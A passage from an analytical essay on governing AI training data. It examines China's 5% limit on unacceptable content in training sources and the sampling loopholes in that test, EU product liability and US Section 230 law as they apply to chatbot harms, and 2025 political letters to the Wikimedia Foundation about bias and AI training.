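The two remaining risks, inaccurate and unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medicine, don't count against a source. A forum full of sincere but mistaken medical advice could therefore pass, unless the reviewer judged the advice "false and harmful" or dangerous to readers. The woman's post about her antidepressant and her sex life should pass too, but a keyword list aimed at pornography might flag it.

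The political categories are broad enough to cover accurate reporting and ordinary criticism. One of them, harming the national image, could apply to a news article about the detention of Uyghurs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft of the companion standard under the title *Cybersecurity Technology*. In the translation's introduction, CSET explains that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

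TC260 took the term "illegal and unhealthy information" from China's general rules on online content, so a Chinese platform that follows those rules has already removed much of what a developer would test for. Developers can also use pre-screened collections, such as the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0. *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) describes this corpus as a curated set of training data.

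### A forum near the limit

By deleting posts, a forum's moderators can determine whether a developer may train a model on any of the forum's text. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 posts and 60 fail. That is 6%, which is over the limit, so the developer may not use the forum. If the moderators then delete half of the failing posts, 30 of the remaining 970 fail, or 3.1%, and the forum qualifies. The developer can now collect the 940 acceptable posts it had to leave out before, along with 30 bad ones that its filter still has to catch.

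The moderators' work might have mattered less under an earlier proposal. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, an October 2023 draft would have blacklisted any source above 5%. The final text has no blacklist, so moderators can clean up a forum that fails and developers can test it again.

Both percentages are estimates from a sample. The usual 95% margin of error is:

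margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of sampled posts that failed and *n* is the number sampled. For the first test, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so the forum's true rate could plausibly be from 4.5% to 7.5%. The developer may have rejected a forum that was within the 5% limit. For the second, the margin is 1.1 points, which gives a range of 2.0% to 4.2%, all below the limit.

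The standard sets no minimum sample size for testing a source, so the limit is easy to get around. If 6% of a forum's posts are bad, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of passing, while a sample of 100 has a 44% chance. The standard doesn't limit retests either, so a developer that drew up to three samples of 100 would get a pass more than 80% of the time.

The result also depends on what the developer counts as one item, which the standard doesn't define. Suppose 3% of a forum's posts are bad, scattered at random among threads of 20 posts. About 46% of the threads would then contain at least one bad post. The forum would easily pass if the developer tested single posts, but fail badly if it tested threads and rejected every one with a bad post.

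Treating a whole domain as one source can hide large differences within a site. Suppose 30% of posts fail in a section that supplies a tenth of the site's text, and 2% fail everywhere else. The overall rate is 4.8%, which is low enough for the developer to collect the whole site. If that section were slightly worse, the developer couldn't collect any of the site. A developer that downloads an open dataset built from Common Crawl can also test the dataset as a single source, without separately testing the forums in it.

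A platform can also pass without removing anything. If the forum with 60 bad posts in 1,000 gained 250 harmless ones, its rate would fall to 4.8%. The test counts only the posts that remain, so it would not penalize a forum for deleting every patient's account of a side effect. Article 7 mentions diversity, but the standard interprets this as having several sources for each language and type of data, and combining foreign sources with domestic ones. Neither requirement would reveal that a subject was missing.

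### Evidence on compliance

*China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing process by 31 October 2026. Filing doesn't seem to guarantee that a company handles its training data properly. During 2026, police inspected filed models and services across the country and found problems with how more than 60% of the companies obtained, labelled or used training data.

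The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published this figure on 6 December without giving the number of companies inspected. It also didn't separate the three kinds of problem, so outsiders can't tell whether companies trained on sources above the 5% limit or just kept poor records. The bureau announced no penalties.

The advice from the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau suggests that poor records were a large part of the problem. 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reports that the bureau found most operators were concentrating on preventing unacceptable output and had no verifiable control over how data moved through their systems. The bureau told companies to make their data sources traceable, and warned that a written policy could count against a company that couldn't prove it had complied.

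The bureau also said that a model's filing doesn't cover the companies that build on it. A pharmacy that offers the public a chatbot has to register and assess the chatbot separately. This requirement closes a gap that the European rules may leave open, but the pharmacy probably can't test the model's original data sources unless the developer shares its records.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, also examined training data when it tested models before release, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. After a campaign against AI misuse in 2026, the regulator said that four large chatbot services, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, had tightened their review of training content. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China cracks down on AI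 misuse* (2026), gives no figures for rejected sources. In April, regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

Outsiders can check very little of this testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Those results cover the models rather than their data sources, and the companies may have run other tests privately.

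Enforcement may also be uneven. In the introduction to its translation of SAMR's standard, CSET questions whether the stricter requirements can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials are reluctant to regulate too much for fear of falling behind.

### Can the test be separated from the censorship?

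A regulator only has to show that the developer skipped a test or used a source that failed. As with the DSA's risk duties, it doesn't have to prove that a forum's posts changed any of a model's answers. The developer can't shift the blame to the forum's moderators or the data's seller. With better sampling rules, an inspector could repeat the test fairly easily.

But the same test enforces state control of speech. A post inciting racial hatred, a pirated novel and a criticism of the government all count equally towards the 5% limit. Censored and scripted text already affects how models answer questions about China, and these rules give developers a legal reason to prefer such text.

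The record-keeping is easy to separate from the censorship. Recording each page's address and a timestamp is useful regardless of what a government bans, and the EU could require it without listing forbidden opinions.

The 5% limit is much harder to separate from censorship. For plainly illegal material such as child sexual abuse images, it would be far too lax, because it would allow a source in which one image in twenty shows abuse. Developers should remove every such image they can find, as LAION did using hashes. A percentage makes more sense for broad categories such as hate speech or misinformation, where a few missed posts are tolerable, but people disagree about what belongs in those categories. Someone in authority has to decide, and any platform that wants developers to use its text then has a reason to delete borderline posts. A democratic government could choose a shorter list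 of prohibited content and let courts review it, but platforms would still have that incentive.

The evidence for excluding whole sources is also weak, since adding some 4chan text made Li and colleagues' model easier to correct. A regulator could keep the sampling requirement but drop the ban. Developers would test each large source, report what share failed in each category, and explain how they had filtered the rest. The results would show whether a forum had failed because of scams or politics, and its owner could dispute them, whereas the Chinese standard doesn't require developers to tell a site that it has failed.

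## Liability for platforms and developers

A developer that fails a source test or publishes a vague summary may be fined, but the fine doesn't compensate people its model has harmed. To get compensation, they have to bring a claim and show that a particular company is liable.

Imagine a large health forum cuts its budget and stops removing false medical advice. Several members post that people can safely take St John's wort, a herbal remedy, with a common antidepressant. The combination can cause serotonin syndrome, which is occasionally fatal. A developer trains a model on the forum's posts, and its chatbot repeats the claim to a man who has never visited the forum. He takes the remedy with the antidepressant and spends a week in hospital.

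In the EU he would have a reasonable claim against the developer and a weak one against the forum. In the United States his claim against the developer would be less certain, and a court would probably dismiss his claim against the forum before trial.

### Why a chatbot counts as a product in the EU

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer took every care. Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the question by including software and AI systems, whether people install them or use them online. It treats AI developers as manufacturers and covers a free chatbot if a company supplies it commercially. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company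 that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

If the man had used a pharmacy's chatbot that ran on the developer's model, he could probably have claimed compensation from both companies. A business that puts its name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer is liable as one, and the developer would have been liable for supplying a defective part. He could have collected the full amount from either company.

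The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older chatbots stay under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies them. Replacing the underlying model could count as a substantial modification if it created new dangers that the developer hadn't foreseen in its original risk assessment.

### Is a false answer only information?

The developer's best defence is in Recital 13, which excludes information from the definition of a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. The developer could argue that its software worked normally and that the man was hurt by a false sentence.

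A defendant would probably cite *Krone*, a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under the old Product Liability Directive. An Austrian newspaper column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a painful skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

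The man could reply that the chatbot's software generated the answer itself, whereas the newspaper only carried a horseradish tip written by a columnist. Under Recital 32 of the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive also covers some digital services that mainly supply information, such as traffic data for a navigation system.

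The man's reading seems better. A chatbot that only writes text can hardly hurt anyone except through its answers, so exempting them all would leave users with almost no protection. The developer's argument would be stronger if the chatbot had searched the web and shown him a forum post word for word. No court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot, because the directive doesn't cover products released before 9 December.

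### What the injured man has to prove

He has to prove that he suffered damage, that the chatbot was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. Damage means death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or personal data. His week in hospital qualifies. The directive doesn't cover financial loss alone, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so nobody could use it to claim compensation for a chatbot's slanted account of Chinese politics.

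A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, given how people will foreseeably use it. The developer might argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and point to a notice advising users to consult a doctor. But under Recital 31, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A court would probably expect a chatbot sold for medical advice to be safer than a general one. It would also matter whether the false answer was a rare accident or the chatbot's usual response.

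Under Article 9, once the man has shown that his claim is plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence in its possession, and may have to compile documents specially for the case. He might get test results, or a list of the websites used in training, that the developer had never published. The court can keep trade secrets confidential. If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The duty applies only to the company he is suing, so if he sues only the developer, he would need some other law to get the forum's moderation records.

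If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the man only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works.

A plaintiff who sues the developer has to prove that the defective chatbot caused his injury. He doesn't have to show where the model learned the false claim, so he avoids most of the difficulty of tracing an answer back to a platform.

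The developer also can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the forum, because Article 13 rules out reductions for a third party's contribution. It can't limit its liability through its terms of use either. It could escape liability by proving that the defect couldn't have been discovered even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available to anyone at the time. Never having tested its chatbot on drug combinations wouldn't meet that standard. The court could still reduce the award if the man had carelessly ignored his doctor's warning.

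### Could the forum's posts be a component?

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. A component can be an "intangible" item, a term that might cover training data. It can also be a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The forum's liability could therefore depend on how the developer got the forum's posts.

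| How the posts reached the chatbot | Are they a component? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A crawler copied them for free | Very unlikely | The forum didn't supply anything to the developer |
| The developer licensed an archive for training | Doubtful | The posts are information, and may not be part of the finished model |
| The chatbot searches a licensed feed as it answers | Most plausible | The chatbot must need the feed for one of its functions |

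Training data could still count as a component even though information is excluded from the definition of a product. Under Recital 36, a component added outside the manufacturer's control has to be a product in its own right, which implies that one added by the manufacturer needn't be. It is harder to argue that a developer who trains a model on posts "integrates" them into it, as a carmaker integrates brakes into a car, because the trained model contains numbers that the posts helped to adjust and only occasionally the wording of a post.

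A live feed is closer to a related service because it resembles the traffic data in a navigation system. If the chatbot looked up members' experiences in the forum's feed whenever someone asked about a drug, the feed could be a related service and the forum its provider.

Wikipedia's business with AI companies shows how a website can move towards the bottom of the table. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, sells bulk access through Wikimedia Enterprise. *Feds aiming for WMF's nonprofit status*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost, reports that in 2025 the foundation released a dataset of English and French articles prepared for machine learning (Bri, Oltrepier and colleagues, 2025). *The "bigg" bosses* reports that the foundation wants more AI companies to pay for access, partly because their heavy use raises its costs (Kolbe, Bri and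 HaeB, 2025). A website looks more like a parts supplier when it prepares and sells text for AI systems than when a crawler copies its pages.

Even if the feed were a component, the forum would have a good defence. A component's maker isn't liable if the defect results from the design of the finished product, and the developer chose to use amateurs' posts to answer medical questions. The man would also have to show that the posts made the chatbot defective, which the directive's presumptions don't expressly cover.

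### Fault claims and late countries

The man could instead sue the forum for negligence under his own country's law, which the directive leaves in place. But the DSA generally protects a website from liability for illegal posts it doesn't know about, and doesn't require it to monitor everything its users write. Mistaken medical advice is also usually legal, so the forum may have had no duty to remove it.

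An AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 would have made some fault claims easier by having courts presume, in certain cases, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal was aimed mainly at companies that supply or use AI, so it might not have helped the man in a claim against a forum.

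His chances also depend on where he lives, because each EU country has to write the Product Liability Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished as of August. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

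In a country that misses the deadline, the man generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they may not be able to give him all its advantages. National laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make the presumptions easier for claimants to use.

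### Section 230 in the United States

If the man lived in the United States and sued the forum, he would first have to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, which generally protects decisions to leave a post up. Section 230 also protects websites that remove material in good faith. The forum's decision to stop moderating medical advice is therefore very close to what the law was written to protect.

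The man might argue that he was suing over the sale of dangerous data, not over publication. Courts sometimes allow claims about a company's own conduct. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said encouraged reckless driving. But the danger in the forum's data came entirely from what its members had written, so a court would probably still apply Section 230.

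The developer has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230, which covers only information that comes from someone else. A company loses the protection if it is even partly responsible for creating the information, and a chatbot that puts forum members' claims into its own words seems to create something new. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have both said that it shouldn't protect generative AI. A developer whose chatbot only quoted a post and linked to it would have a better argument.

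### Moderation as protected expression

Even if Congress amended Section 230, the First Amendment would still limit what a government could require of platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that a platform, like a newspaper editor, makes expressive choices when it decides which posts to include in its feed and how to order them. A state can't override those choices just to produce a better balance of views.

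A law that made the forum delete lawful medical advice or keep certain posts to improve AI training data would face the same objection. The majority left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so a law about those feeds might have a better chance of being upheld.

*Moody* can also work against platforms. If ranking posts is a platform's own expression, someone harmed by the ranking can argue that Section 230 doesn't apply, because it shields platforms only from liability for other people's speech. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who then died attempting it. Another appeals court ruled for Facebook on a similar issue in 2025. The man's forum would therefore face more risk if its software had promoted the posts about St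 John's wort than if it had only left them up.

### Was anyone negligent?

Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. American courts have been reluctant to impose such a duty on publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that the ideas in it weren't a product.

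The same court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be a product too. The man would argue that the chatbot is like the charts, while its developer would compare it to the mushroom book.

A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death. She let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. As an early trial court ruling, it doesn't bind other judges, but it suggests that the man should base his claim on the developer's failure to test the chatbot or restrict its medical answers.

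Courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose the false claim leads to ten injuries a year through the chatbot, each costing $50,000. The developer could prevent all ten by testing answers about drug combinations for $200,000. That would avoid $500,000 in losses, so the developer was negligent not to do it. Restoring the forum's moderation would cost $400,000 and might prevent only one injury, or $50,000 in losses, because other websites make the same claim. On these figures, the forum wasn't negligent towards the chatbot's users.

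The result changes if the posts also injure ten of the forum's own readers each year. Moderation would then avoid another $500,000 in losses and would clearly be worth paying for. Harm to a forum's own readers is usually a much stronger reason to remove dangerous advice than harm to a model's users, although Section 230 would probably protect the forum from lawsuits by either group.

### Who should have to pay?

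The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should usually fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. When a chatbot's answer causes injury, that is generally the developer. The developer can test the finished chatbot and correct a dangerous answer whichever website it came from, whereas a forum can remove only its own posts. The developer also earns money from the chatbot and can include the cost of injuries in its price.

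Making developers pay damages could harm users. A cautious developer might drop every patient forum from its corpus or have its chatbot refuse medical questions. People could then lose accurate information about side effects along with the false advice. Courts could reduce this risk by asking whether the developer took sensible precautions, instead of treating every mistake as a defect.

The best argument for making the forum pay is that it alone knew it had stopped moderating. If it had licensed its posts as a well-moderated archive and then quietly dismissed its moderators, it would have kept its licence fee while the developer carried the risk, perhaps without noticing the change until someone was hurt.

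A contract can deal with much of this. A developer buying a forum's posts could require the forum to report major changes in its moderation and claim money back if the forum misled it. This would keep the forum's liability in proportion to what it promised and earned. A forum whose posts a crawler copied for free would owe nothing, which seems fair because it made no promise and received no payment.

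Sharing liability protects the injured person if one of the companies can't pay, but it can be harsh on the smaller company. Under the EU directive, an injured person can collect the whole award from any company that is liable. Suppose a court awarded the man €300,000 and considered the forum a tenth responsible. If the developer was bankrupt, the forum would have to pay the full €300,000, with little hope of recovering the €270,000 beyond its share. The developer should therefore ordinarily be liable to the injured person, with a right to recover from a platform that misled it.

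### What liability would do to forums

If a forum had to pay for dangerous posts it left up but not for useful posts it removed, it would have a strong reason to delete both. Suppose 100 posts discuss taking an antidepressant with other medicines, and five are dangerously wrong. Volunteers without medical training might not be able to tell which five. The forum would be safest deleting all 100, including the 95 that could help readers and models.

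A website may have to resist hundreds of complaints a year about its content. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, received 664 requests to change or remove content in 2024, not counting copyright complaints, and granted four, according to *The Internet Still Works* (2026) from EFF, a digital rights group that supports Section 230. A decade earlier, the foundation had received 304 over two years. EFF also reports that the foundation has expanded its legal team to defend its editors. A small forum without lawyers would find it much easier to delete the disputed posts than to defend them.

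Legal duties can also put volunteers at risk. The Wikimedia Foundation went to court in Britain over Online Safety Act rules that might require it to verify users' identities. It argued that verification could expose them to stalking, lawsuits or even imprisonment by authoritarian governments. Kolbe, Smallbones and HaeB (2025) report in *Wikimedia Foundation loses a round in court* that a judge dismissed the case but warned that his decision didn't allow the government to impose rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. An anonymous editor who joined the case gave extensive evidence of threats against Wikipedia's administrators.

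Developers also bear legal costs, but they can usually spread them over many paying customers. A volunteer who removes spam from a health forum has no customers to share the cost. If volunteers could be sued over what a distant company's model had learned, many would reasonably stop moderating.

### The letters to Wikipedia

A government that can hold platforms responsible for what models learn might also use that power to influence what platforms publish. In 2025 American officials and legislators sent the Wikimedia Foundation several letters about bias and foreign manipulation on Wikipedia, and four of the letters mentioned AI.

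Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney for the District of Columbia, suggested in a letter to the Wikimedia Foundation on 24 April that it might be breaking the conditions of its tax exemption. He warned that if foreign actors manipulated Wikipedia, its relationship with AI companies could "launder information" for those actors, according to The Free Press, which first reported the letter. He gave no examples of the propaganda he alleged. He asked for the foundation's contracts with AI companies and search engines, and for details of how it assessed the integrity of senior editors.

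In his twelfth question, Martin reasonably asked what happens when Wikipedia deletes harmful or illegal content that it has shared with others, and how it limits the effects on models' training data. The Wikipedian's *Wikipedia Got a Letter from the Government the Other Day*, a commentary that reproduces his letter, calls the question interesting but argues that AI companies should answer it, because they decide when to update their training data.

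Less than a week later, 23 members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote a letter about antisemitism and bias against Israel (Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2025). They describe Wikipedia as a key source for large language models and cite an Anti-Defamation League report that accused about 30 editors of a coordinated campaign. They also acknowledge that Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected group of volunteers, had already banned eight editors from articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including five of those accused in the report.

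In August, James Comer and Nancy Mace, writing for the House Oversight Committee (2025), cited research on pro-Russian manipulation of Wikipedia and other sources used to train chatbots. They asked for the names, IP addresses and activity logs of editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had disciplined.

Senator Ted Cruz made the most direct connection between editing and AI in a letter reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*. He wrote that Wikipedia shapes "what technology will produce tomorrow" and objected to the editors' list of reliable sources, which rates CNN above Fox News on politics. The same month, his committee scheduled a hearing about government pressure on technology companies to censor speech, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz*.

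The foundation responded publicly to Martin's letter, saying that nearly 260,000 volunteers oversee moderation through a process it called "open and transparent for all to see". It added that their work follows policies on neutrality, verifiable sources and original research, and that it would explain this "in the appropriate forum". It told the press that it welcomed the chance to answer Comer and Mace's questions. Neither statement mentioned AI training. The foundation's general counsel had replied to the House members in May, and Comer and Mace later cited that reply as an acknowledgment of action against misconduct by editors.

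Critics saw the letters as threats to free speech. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told The Free Press that anything on a US attorney's letterhead carries "an implicit threat" of prosecution or investigation. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. This overstates the limits on Congress, which has broad powers to gather information for possible legislation. But demanding volunteers' identities could scare people away from editing even if Congress passed no law.

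Organised manipulation of Wikipedia is a legitimate concern and could affect models. But all four letters went to the foundation, not to the companies that chose to train on its articles. If a law made the foundation liable for what models learn from Wikipedia, a future official could present a complaint about how Wikipedia treats Fox News as an AI safety issue. Courts might eventually reject the complaint, but volunteers would face the threat until then.

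Developers can answer Martin's twelfth question with much less risk to free speech. Most of Wikipedia's edit history is public, so developers can check before each training run whether editors have corrected or removed a passage.
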